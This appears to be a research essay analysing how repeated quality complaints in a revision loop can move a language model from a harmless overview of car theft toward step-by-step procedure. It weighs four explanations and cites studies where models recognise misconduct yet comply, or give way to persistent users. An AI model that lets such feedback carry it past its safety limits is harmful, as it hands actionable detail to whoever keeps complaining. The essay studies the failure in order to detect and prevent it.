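# How feedback on quality can push a language model past its safety training

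## What happens when a user only asks for a better answer

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a given text plausibly. Developers train these assistants to give useful answers and to withhold material that would help someone do serious harm. Much of the research on how safety training fails is about what users ask for. Less attention has gone to users who ask for nothing new and only complain that the answer is too short, too vague or not encyclopedic enough.

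*Quality feedback* here means a user message that criticises an answer's length, detail or style without specifying new content. *Quality-critique escalation* is our term for the pattern in which repeated quality feedback moves a model's answers from acceptable to harmful detail, since the literature has no settled name for it. This can happen only in a *revision loop*, where the model answers, receives feedback and answers again with the earlier text still in its context.

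### Four versions of one article

In an invented example, a user asks for an encyclopedia-style article on how car thieves work. Car owners, insurers, crime novelists and students all have reasons to want one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's policy permits an answer, but only as a broad overview of commonly known methods. The user then complains three times.

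| Version | What came before it | Kind of content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The original request | A broad overview: general families of method, who steals cars and why, how owners protect themselves |
| 2 | A complaint that the article is too short | The same outline with more under each heading: some history, how manufacturers responded, why protections fail in general terms |
| 3 | A complaint that it is vague | Particulars where there used to be categories: named equipment, named weaknesses, the vehicles that have them |
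| 4 | A complaint that it still lacks the depth of a reference work | Procedure: an order of steps and the conditions under which they work |

The versions at the top and bottom of the table differ in *operational detail*, meaning specifics that someone could act on. Version 1 has none, and version 4 is almost entirely operational detail. Version 2 is probably fine. Version 3 stops being acceptable at some point, but sensible people would disagree about which sentence that is.

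None of the three complaints mentions equipment, vehicles or steps; the model added those itself. Each time, it could have expanded the article by covering the law, the insurance market, the trade in stolen parts or the history of the car lock instead. A version 4 twice as long could leave out all operational detail and be a better encyclopedia article as a result. Either kind of addition would address the complaint "too short", so the model chooses which to make.

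### How assistants learn to help and to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Developers then show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and, after that, train it on preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a *reward model*, which scores answers, and use the scores to train the assistant.

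The reward model usually scores each answer *y* to a prompt *x* with a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Training fits these scores so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equals σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and if the gap is wide, the rater will almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring one. Unless the developer trains separate scores for separate qualities, the assistant is trained on one number that combines everything the raters cared about, including usefulness and danger.

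The raters can be people or other models. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, treat reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback as attempts to align models with human values and intentions. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Either way, the aim is to make outputs more helpful and less harmful, and it is not obvious how well the method reduces harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because the quality of such feedback and its effectiveness as a safety measure remained unclear.

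*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful. Yuan and colleagues write that, in its plain form, it treats the safety of a prompt as binary, so the model either complies in full or refuses outright. A developer who sets the boundary too strictly gets *over-refusal*, where the assistant declines harmless requests or answers them less fully. *Partial compliance* is an answer between these extremes that gives general information but leaves out operational detail. Version 1 of the car-theft article is partial compliance if we read the request as asking for everything a car thief knows.

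Many requests don't fit the binary well. A *dual-use request* has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm, depending on how detailed the answer is. The car-theft article is a mild example, and biology has more serious ones. Yuan and colleagues classify most high-risk biology questions as dual-use, since the same question could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack.

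### Why the detail matters more than the subject

The subject of a dual-use request is a poor guide to the harm an answer could do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, applies this principle in its rule on information hazards. Models should not provide "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit or harmful activities. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, they should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions or calculations. For example, a model may give a general overview of an illegal drug, including its dangers and legal status, but not the quantities and conditions used to manufacture it. The rule has no exception for informational or historical questions, so a complaint that an article is not encyclopedic enough does not expand what the article may contain.

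*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for the reverse process, in which a model takes a draft reply that goes too far and makes it less harmful. The model replaces specifics with bare statements, implies tactics that the draft named, and describes actions that the draft gave instructions for. It keeps the topic and overall structure. In the car-theft example, this would mean moving from version 4 towards version 1. The procedure is meant to produce training material and doesn't measure how much harm each change removes.

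If the harm comes from the detail, a grader has to look at the answer. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) grades the severity of prompts and responses separately, using tiers that depend partly on how much detail a text contains. In one of its worked examples, the prompt is in the medium bin because it names a subject, while the response is in the high bin because it gives detailed instructions on that subject. The prompts in its dataset had a median length of 21 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the responses a median of 221, so an answer had a lot of room to go further than its question.

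Refusals appear to depend on what an answer would provide. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.7% of the refused benchmark requests that the classifiers agreed on were for something operational. When the experimenters rewrote 265 refused requests to change the thing asked for, 263 of the new versions got an answer every time, against about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. This hints at a weakness, because in quality-critique escalation the user asks for the same thing, an article, from beginning to end.

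Some harms depend little on how detailed an answer is. If a scientist asks a model to shorten a methods section so that it no longer mentions fabricated data, the omission causes the harm. A stated criminal purpose can also be enough to make a request harmful, whatever the level of detail.

### Three situations that resemble it

The reader of the car-theft article has not stated a harmful purpose, unlike the users in OpenAI's examples of requests a model should refuse. *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) uses the example of a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting, and gives a one-line refusal as the ideal response. The current rules, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, go further. They say a model should refuse a user who indicates illicit intent even if it would have given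 the same information in another context. For example, it should do a school geometry calculation for a curious user but not for one who has said the result will be used to make a bomb.

A disguised request hides the purpose but still names the harmful content. Yuan and colleagues show a pair of prompts about fireworks that ask for the same technical values. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. This failure is closely related to the one at issue here, but a safety check could have found the list of dangerous values in the prompt. In the car-theft conversation, no user turn contains such a list. A check that reads only the user's turns would find a request for an encyclopedia article followed by three complaints about quality.

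Ordinary editing is the hardest case to separate from an attempt to get past safety training, because the complaints are the same and nearly always legitimate. People often send back drafts for being thin or vague, and a good assistant should improve them. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, built a revision loop for this purpose. A model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it with all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the loop improved performance by about 20 percentage points on average. On the task of writing a sentence that contains a long list of required concepts, the score rose from 29.0 to 49.7 in three rounds.

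Madaan and colleagues also varied the feedback. When the model had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. When it had to make code faster, the gaps were small (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8). "Too short" is closer to generic criticism, which still helped. The experiments used models from 2023 and feedback that the model wrote itself, so they do not show how current assistants respond to an irritated person. They also did not measure harm. Madaan and colleagues did find that one aspect of an answer could improve over the rounds while another declined, so they had the model score several aspects separately. A loop that never scores harm could still miss a decline in safety.

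OpenAI's rules allow a model to translate, summarise or correct text that a user supplies, even if the model would not be allowed to write that text itself, because the user already has it and the added risk is minimal. The model may not add new disallowed content or refine "dangerous details". The car-theft article is the model's own work, and making it longer means adding to it. Fixing the grammar of version 1 is therefore harmless editing, but filling in the particulars of version 3 is new disclosure, even if it feels like revising the same draft. Under the same rules, a model's own previous messages have no authority and should not affect how it interprets higher-level principles, so the earlier draft does not justify adding more.

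### The user may have no plan

A student padding out an assignment and a person who intends to steal a car can send the same complaints in the same order. The student may not notice that version 4 has become a set of instructions, and may post it online, where other people can use it. The definition of quality-critique escalation is therefore based on how the answers change, whatever the user's motive, so it covers accidents as well as misuse.

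Asking users about their intent would not separate the thief from the student, since the thief can claim to be a student. OpenAI also tells its models never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume the best and comply. That seems right for a product that serves mostly honest people. But if a user only ever complains about quality, the model has to set the limit by what the new version contains.

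### How direct the evidence is

As of late 2026, no study or developer document appears to have isolated or named the pattern, so the evidence is mostly indirect. An experiment that isolated it would start with an acceptable request, give only feedback on quality, and grade the harm in each version of the answer. It would also need a comparison, such as conversations of the same length without the feedback.

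The closest description from a developer is by Yuan and colleagues, who describe attackers who use a legitimate-seeming pretext and "nudge the model from high-level discussion into operational specifics". The same shift happens in the car-theft example. But Yuan and colleagues are describing deliberate attacks, and they do not separate complaints about quality from other ways of nudging the model.

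The closest experiment is in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?* by Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026). They tested eight models on requests for help with scientific misconduct and coded each request for features such as its stated goal. Models refused requests framed as improving a document about 7 percentage points less often than requests with the stated goal of misleading others, after controls for how explicit the misconduct was, its category and the user's intent. The researchers then tried to confirm the effect by rewriting requests from the misleading goal to the document-quality goal, but only 13 rewrites passed their checks. Refusal fell from 44.2% to 41%, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from a drop of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so the true effect could well be zero. Every test was also a single turn in which the user asked for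 the misconduct, so the study tested disguised requests rather than quality feedback.

Another of their results may matter more for revision. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the models directly whether the most covert requests involved misconduct, the models correctly identified 91% of them, but they refused only about a third when given the same requests as tasks. The questions and tasks came in separate conversations, so the results don't show whether a model detected the problem while it was writing. Still, the gap makes it plausible that an assistant could correctly label version 4 of the car-theft article as unsafe when asked, yet write it when told only to improve the article.

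*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models which at first refused became more likely to comply as a simulated user persisted, and that more explicit harm in the user's latest messages could not account for this change. The earlier conversation may therefore have contributed. However, the simulated user was pursuing a harmful goal from the start, so the result does not show what effect mere dissatisfaction with an article would have had.

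## Four explanations and what each predicts

At least four things could explain why a model goes from version 1 of the car-theft article to version 3. The complaints may have changed the balance between helpfulness and harm. They may contain nothing that triggers a refusal. The model may be staying consistent with the draft it has already written. Or each new turn may be another chance to fail, whatever the user says.

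Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes. Training a model to be suspicious of complaints will achieve little if the problem lies in the draft, and it will annoy many users who only wanted a longer article.

### A complaint changes the trade-off

On a dual-use request, a more helpful answer can also be more harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues measured this tension at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the company's models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which was then counted as the worse one.

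The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one dataset performed far below chance on the other, whereas it should perform at about chance if the two qualities were unrelated. The model trained only on helpfulness tended to pick the reply that the harmlessness data marked as bad. *Safe RLHF* (2023) illustrates why with two answers to a harmful question, where the more complete answer ranks higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness.

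An invented example shows how a complaint could matter here. Suppose the training reward is helpfulness minus 2.2 times harm for an answer, and 0 for a refusal. A complaint cuts the helpfulness of the criticised version to 0.3, because this user has just rejected it, and a further complaint cuts it to 0.1, where it stays. The last four columns give the rewards, with the highest in bold.

| Answer | Helpfulness at first | Harm | First request | After one complaint | After two | After three |
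| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | **0.39** | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Version 2 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.37 | **0.37** | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Version 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.08** | −0.47 |
| Version 4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Refusal | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Version 1 is narrowly the best choice at first, followed by version 2, then version 3, and finally refusal, although neither the weight on harm nor the harm of any version changes. Version 3 is seven times as harmful as version 1 and scores poorly throughout, but after two complaints everything safer scores below zero.

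Raising the weight from 2.2 to 2.5 would make refusal the best choice after the second complaint, and version 3 would never appear. But the model would also refuse the student who only needed more pages.

The example also leaves out the harmless way to expand the article, which is to add material on law, insurance and history. With a helpfulness of 0.6 and the same harm as version 1, such an article would score 0.49 and easily beat version 2. So the trade-off explanation works only if training tends to give less credit for this kind of expansion than for operational detail. I find that plausible when the complaint is "too vague", but much less so when it is "too short".

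The table also makes a more important simplification. The assistant does not consult rewards when it writes; instead, training makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely, and the assistant carries these habits into new conversations. The table therefore shows what training would favour if it included conversations with complaints and scored each reply in light of them. If training covered only opening requests, the habit would have to carry over from somewhere else.

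The early data was weak on later turns of a conversation. Bai and colleagues write that, because the crowdworkers who probed for harm always chose the more harmful reply, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn. The data showed only what to avoid. Some early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, manually adjusting the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

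The researchers also found less conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in larger reward models. When they raised the weight on harmlessness in training from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the source of the conflict inside reward models. They trained 54 of them on the data that Bai and colleagues had collected, some for helpfulness or harmlessness alone and some for both. Those trained for both often did worse than those trained for one aim. On harmlessness tasks, they were right on only about 62% of the examples that at least one single-aim model got right. They kept most of the ability to prefer refusals of offensive requests (87%) but less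 than half of it for dangerous requests (43%).

Nearly half of the neurons associated with either aim were associated with both. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, activity from a helpfulness specialist and activity from a harmlessness specialist had opposite effects. The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero, even when they ranked the answers correctly. The trade-off explanation depends on narrow margins, because a small change in perceived helpfulness could then reverse a ranking. But these were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and the trend Bai and colleagues found suggests that larger ones would be less affected. I would not assume that margins are this narrow in the reward models behind current assistants.

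### A complaint contains nothing alarming

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two general reasons why safety training fails. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and sometimes it cannot do all three. The trade-off explanation is a special case of this. The other is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns from a vast range of text but receives safety training on a much narrower range, so it can be competent at tasks that its safety training did not cover. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 far more often than plain harmful requests did.

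Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither problem, because competing objectives come from what training optimises, and a larger model acquires new abilities that safety training may not reach. The finding that larger reward models handle the tension between objectives better counts somewhat against the first reason, though ranking two answers correctly is easier than behaving well in a long conversation.

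Mismatched generalization could explain why a model complies with a message as ordinary as "make it longer", although the term usually brings strange inputs to mind. Examples in refusal training mostly name something harmful, so a model can learn to refuse when it sees such names. Complaints about length and style presumably appear almost entirely in the helpfulness data, where the right response is to comply. A model that learned both lessons well would respond to such a complaint by writing version 3.

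Some evidence suggests that refusal depends on alarming content in the request. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates a model's internal activity into features, some tied to harmful content and others to refusing. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features and made refusal less likely, while suppressing random features had much less effect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that models responded more consistently to harmful requests that contained obvious alarm words. The correlation was only 0.18, and Larsen treats it as a lead to follow up. o3's responses to the two fireworks prompts from Yuan and colleagues also suggest that alarming content matters.

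A model can also give harmful detail when the request isn't alarming. In one worked example from *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, the prompt has a severity of 0, but the response falls in the medium bin because the model added procedural detail that nobody had asked for. The paper's label for this is "unsolicited elaboration", which would be a fair description of version 3. In the paper's example, though, the model added the detail after a single prompt, without any complaint from the user.

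A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as they read requests. At the end of the user's instruction, the activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, it mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. When the models went on to answer a harmful request, their activity resembled that for harmful requests at the earlier point and that for acceptable requests at the later one.

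The researchers then artificially strengthened each signal. A stronger harmfulness signal made the models classify harmless requests as harmful. A stronger refusal signal tended to produce refusals without changing that classification. So a model can classify a request as harmful and still comply. This is consistent with the gap Meguimtsop and Acuna found between recognising misconduct and refusing to help with it.

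When a model processes the complaint "too vague", its context also contains the original request and an article about stealing cars. Nothing in how language models work limits a harm check to the latest message. The wording explanation therefore works only if refusal depends mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on the rest of the conversation or on the text the model is about to produce. The studies above make this believable only for single messages, since none of them put a complaint after a draft.

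### The model stays consistent with its own draft

A language model continues text, and after version 2 that text shows an assistant writing about car theft in some detail, so the most likely continuation is more of the same. Wei and colleagues argued that once a model has begun a reply, its early training makes it much more likely to carry on than to reverse abruptly. The consistency explanation extends this idea from one reply to a whole revision loop.

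The best evidence comes from experiments on mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) controlled the share of wrong answers in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose, including in larger models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts left in the context. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. Neither external feedback nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect.

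Operational detail is not a mistake in this sense, since version 3 may be accurate, but the studies' finding about inheritance still applies. If a new attempt inherits the structure of the old one even when the old one was wrong, it could just as easily inherit the old one's level of detail.

It is uncertain how far this applies to current assistants, and consistency may be a serious problem in some models and a minor one in others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. But Cheng and colleagues later called contextual drag a persistent failure of current reasoning systems. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how well models solved the same problems with and without earlier errors in view. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so being good at a problem offered almost no protection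 against earlier errors, and 0.73 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

*TurnFlow* (2026) studies a setting closer to a revision loop. The experimenters took tasks that models repeatedly failed over several turns and put all the user's facts, constraints and final question into a single prompt. A substantial share of the failures disappeared. In some of the failed conversations, the model first recognised a limit on capacity, then gradually accommodated growing demands and finally produced a plan that ignored the limit. But the users in those conversations asked for more each time. Merging the turns also removes both the model's earlier answers and the back-and-forth, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the failures.

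The explanation itself also has a problem. Version 1 is a harmless overview, so a model that was only being consistent would write version 1 again. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies feedback that only asks for another attempt, which is similar to "too short", and reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on single-turn problems tended to repeat their first answer. This result is also a problem for the trade-off explanation, which requires the model to respond to dissatisfaction.

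The consistency explanation can still hold if the model keeps some things and changes others. When the user rejects a draft, the model has to change something, so it keeps the subject, outline and level of detail and adds a little. Each version then sets a minimum for the next. A refusal in the context should instead make another refusal more likely, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* interprets some refusals as the model continuing the policy of its previous turn.

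### Every turn is another chance to fail

The explanation easiest to overlook is chance. A model's replies vary at random, so if a user asks for enough versions, one may contain something the model was trained not to write, even if the complaints have no effect.

If the reply on turn *i* contains harmful detail with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* replies does is

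1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If every turn carries the same 5% chance, an invented figure, this comes to about 19% over four versions and 40% over ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this formula for the risk that a deployed model misbehaves at least once over many separate queries. The paper reports that many queries have a small chance of producing harmful output, often below 1%, including some queries that the model nearly always refuses.

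Larsen measured the variation directly by giving 876 harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests did not always get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Even at the lowest temperature, 5–12% of requests changed label. Some of this variation is noise in the grading, since the two judge models agreed on only 89% of the responses they both labelled.

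Responses varied most where it was unclear what counted as harmful. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. In the model Larsen studied most closely, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. It is also unclear whether an encyclopedia article on car theft is harmful, so responses to a request for one may vary more than responses to an openly criminal request. The four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a leading assistant's responses may vary less.

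The weak assumption is that turns are independent draws from the same distribution. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes a condition in which the model first answers a harmless factual question on the same topic. That exchange lowered compliance with the next request on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points overall. If the turns were independent, it would have made no difference. However, the requests in that experiment asked for a negative opinion of some institution, and a model might treat requests for operational detail differently.

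More turns don't reliably mean fewer refusals either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refuse in a single exchange and in longer tasks that involve software tools. Four refused more often in the longer tasks and four less often. The two evaluations were built independently, and the paper does not present them as a controlled comparison, so I take this as only weak evidence against the idea that extra turns are harmful in themselves.

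### Predictions that would tell them apart

In an ordinary conversation, all four explanations predict that the model may produce a harmful version after enough complaints. Their predictions differ when an experimenter changes one part of the conversation and keeps the rest the same.

| Explanation | Harm should rise when | Harm should not rise when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade-off | The user is dissatisfied with the amount of detail, even if no earlier draft is in view | The user asks for a neutral rewrite, or says the article is too long |
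| Wording | The message that prompts the new version names nothing harmful | The user openly asks for the same details |
| Consistency | The context contains a draft by the model, especially a detailed one | The experimenter removes the draft or replaces it with a refusal |
| Repeated chances | The user asks for any new version, with or without a complaint; only the worst version so far gets worse | The measure is the average harm of each version, which should stay level |

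The most useful comparison is a neutral rewrite, where the user asks three times for the article again "in different words". If the fourth version is as harmful on average as it would have been after three complaints, the complaints themselves don't matter. To test repeated chances on their own, an experimenter could generate version 1 four times in separate conversations. If repeated chances explain the harm, the worst of those four should be about as bad as the worst article in a four-version conversation.

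The trade-off and wording explanations predict different responses when a user openly asks for named equipment. That user wants at least as much detail as one who complains that an answer is "too vague". If only the trade-off matters, the open request should therefore produce at least as much operational detail as the complaint. If wording matters, the model should refuse the open request but comply with the complaint. The trade-off explanation can also be tested without an assistant, using only a reward model. Adding the complaint to the reward model's input should strengthen its preference for the more operational version.

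The effects could also combine. A chance lapse might produce the first operational detail, and the model might then keep it in every later version to stay consistent. If so, the harmfulness of its responses would jump at unpredictable points and rarely fall back. A steady rise from one complaint to the next would fit the trade-off explanation better.

If a study records whether a model *ever* gave in during a conversation, the total can only go up with more turns, so repeated chances could explain all of the increase. Grading each version separately can show whether version 4 is more harmful on average than version 1.

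## What human raters and reward models prefer

The trade-off explanation works only if training rewards version 1 of the car-theft article less than a version with more operational detail. Researchers can check part of this by having people and reward models rate answers. Nobody appears to have done so for the most important case, where a model rewrites a borderline answer after a complaint. Existing measurements cover opening requests, answer length and users' reactions in ordinary chat.

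### How people rate an answer that holds something back

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate a chatbot's answers to requests that could be innocent or not, depending on who was asking. Each participant saw eight requests, four with a benign motive and four with a malicious one, and rated the responses as if the motive were their own. That gave 3,840 rated request-response pairs. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance in five styles, from full compliance to flat refusal. The table gives the estimated difference in ratings from full compliance on seven-point scales.

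| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |

Partial compliance is easily the least unpopular way to hold something back. It lowers scores on all four measures by less than half as much as a flat refusal does. But it still lowers satisfaction by almost a point and a half, and a mildly dissatisfied user is the kind of user who writes back to say that an article is too vague.

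The motive explained only 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the style of the response explained about 22%. People playing a malicious role also preferred full compliance.

Zheng and colleagues argue that malicious users took refusals worse than benign users did, but their design makes this hard to establish. They added a term for whether the chatbot had treated the user correctly, which is fully determined by the user's motive and whether the chatbot refused, so the coefficients have to be added together to be interpreted. Combined, they show that partial compliance lowers helpfulness by about 1.6 points when the motive is benign and 1.3 when it is malicious, so benign users react, if anything, slightly worse. This weakens the case for treating complaints as a sign of bad intent.

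Participants chose between a complete and an incomplete answer to harmless questions, such as how vaccines work and what a balanced diet does for you, and the researchers screened every response for harmful content. The participants' ratings are therefore not evidence that people want dangerous answers, and we can't infer from them whether participants would prefer version 4 of the car-theft article to version 1.

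GPT-4o was also instructed to make the partial answers vague, ambiguous or incomplete without admitting it. A good version 1 doesn't have to be any of those things, so the study probably overstates how much people would dislike it.

### How reward models score the same answers

Zheng and colleagues then tested which style models use when they aren't told which to use. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45 harmless-looking requests of their own and 440 from CASE-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look harmful until someone supplies the context. The models used partial compliance less often than the other ways of refusing. All nine predate safe-completion, the OpenAI training method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, so newer assistants may behave differently.

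The researchers also scored all five styles with six reward models (five public ones and GPT-4o acting as a judge). Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four kinds of refusal, although the human participants had liked it best. Several reward models scored flat refusal highest when the motive was malicious, but two ranked full compliance first on the CASE-Bench requests whatever the motive.

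This matters because version 1 is the answer the assistant ought to keep giving after a user complains. If a reward model scores partial compliance below both full compliance and refusal, training pushes the assistant towards one or the other. In the invented reward table from the last section, version 1 beat version 2 on the first request by only 0.02. If a reward model lowered version 1's score by 0.03, training would push the assistant to give version 2 from the start, before the user had complained.

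Whether the assistant moves towards full compliance or refusal should depend on how the request looks. On harmless-looking requests, the reward models favoured full and partial compliance when the motive was benign, and refusals when it was malicious. Partial compliance therefore does not always score badly, and the penalty may be smallest where the request seems most innocent. However, a user who wants a longer encyclopedia article states no bad motive, and in that setting the main alternative to partial compliance is full compliance, which is where quality-critique escalation leads.

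### Whether longer answers score higher

For the complaint "too short", the relevant question is whether training rewards length itself. Even a slight preference could matter, because training amplifies it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from a standard result about the assistant that training would ideally produce:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

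Here π₀ is how likely the assistant was to write answer *y* to prompt *x* before this training, π is how likely it is afterwards, and β controls how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its earlier behavior. Suppose raters who see two equally good answers pick the longer one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices scores the longer answer 0.2 higher. If the assistant used to write both answers equally often and β is 0.1, it will write the longer one 88% of the time after training. The numbers are invented, but they show how a slight preference among raters could make an assistant noticeably long-winded.

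Measured preferences for length vary a lot between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, since a correct solution can be padded and stay correct. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the padded and unpadded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

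None of the five reward models reliably picked the correct answer regardless of its length. The oldest, built on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but it picked the correct answer at a high rate when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite problem and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

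On a broader benchmark, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.611 for the DeBERTa model and 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer ones. The smaller correlation may not reflect a bias, because longer answers are often better. Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Llama-8B among the models that overcorrected for length, and a reward model that penalizes padding but still tends to give longer answers higher scores could be rewarding content. If so, repeating version 1 in more words would not raise its score much. Adding new details would, and adding a section on insurance might, but the correlation doesn't show which would raise it more.

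*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still treats length bias as a current problem, and lists other superficial features that can raise a score, such as bold text and exclamation marks. This is mildly reassuring in the case of the user who wants something more encyclopedic, since headings and emphasis add no operational detail.

These are all measurements of reward models, which learn from raters' choices. Higher scores for longer answers therefore suggest that raters prefer length too, but we can't tell from the scores how strong that preference is or how much of it is a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

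### What happens when developers correct for length

The simplest corrections change how the reward model learns. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines two of them. The first balances the training examples by length. The second treats the score as the sum of a quality term and a length term, *r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_q(*x*, *y*) + ρ · len(*y*), and includes the length term during training so that the rest of the model can fit quality.

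Fein and colleagues corrected reward models that were already trained by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removing it. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models on the broader benchmark dropped only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

But removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither changed under the same training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the features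 a reward model favors tend to occur together, so when training can no longer increase the reward through one of them, it will do so through another.

They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish the two, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Someone has to use the corrected reward model for training or selection and examine the resulting outputs.

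When told that the car-theft article is "too vague", an assistant that has learned to be brief might add operational detail that could help a thief, because naming a tool takes fewer words than a paragraph on the history of locks. This is a guess, since Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence, accuracy and agreement with the user, but not harm.

Fein and colleagues found two other biases that may matter as much as length when a user complains. One is against hedging. The reward models' accuracy at picking a correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when the answer began with an expression of uncertainty. Many cautious overviews hedge, and a user who calls one "too vague" is complaining about the same quality.

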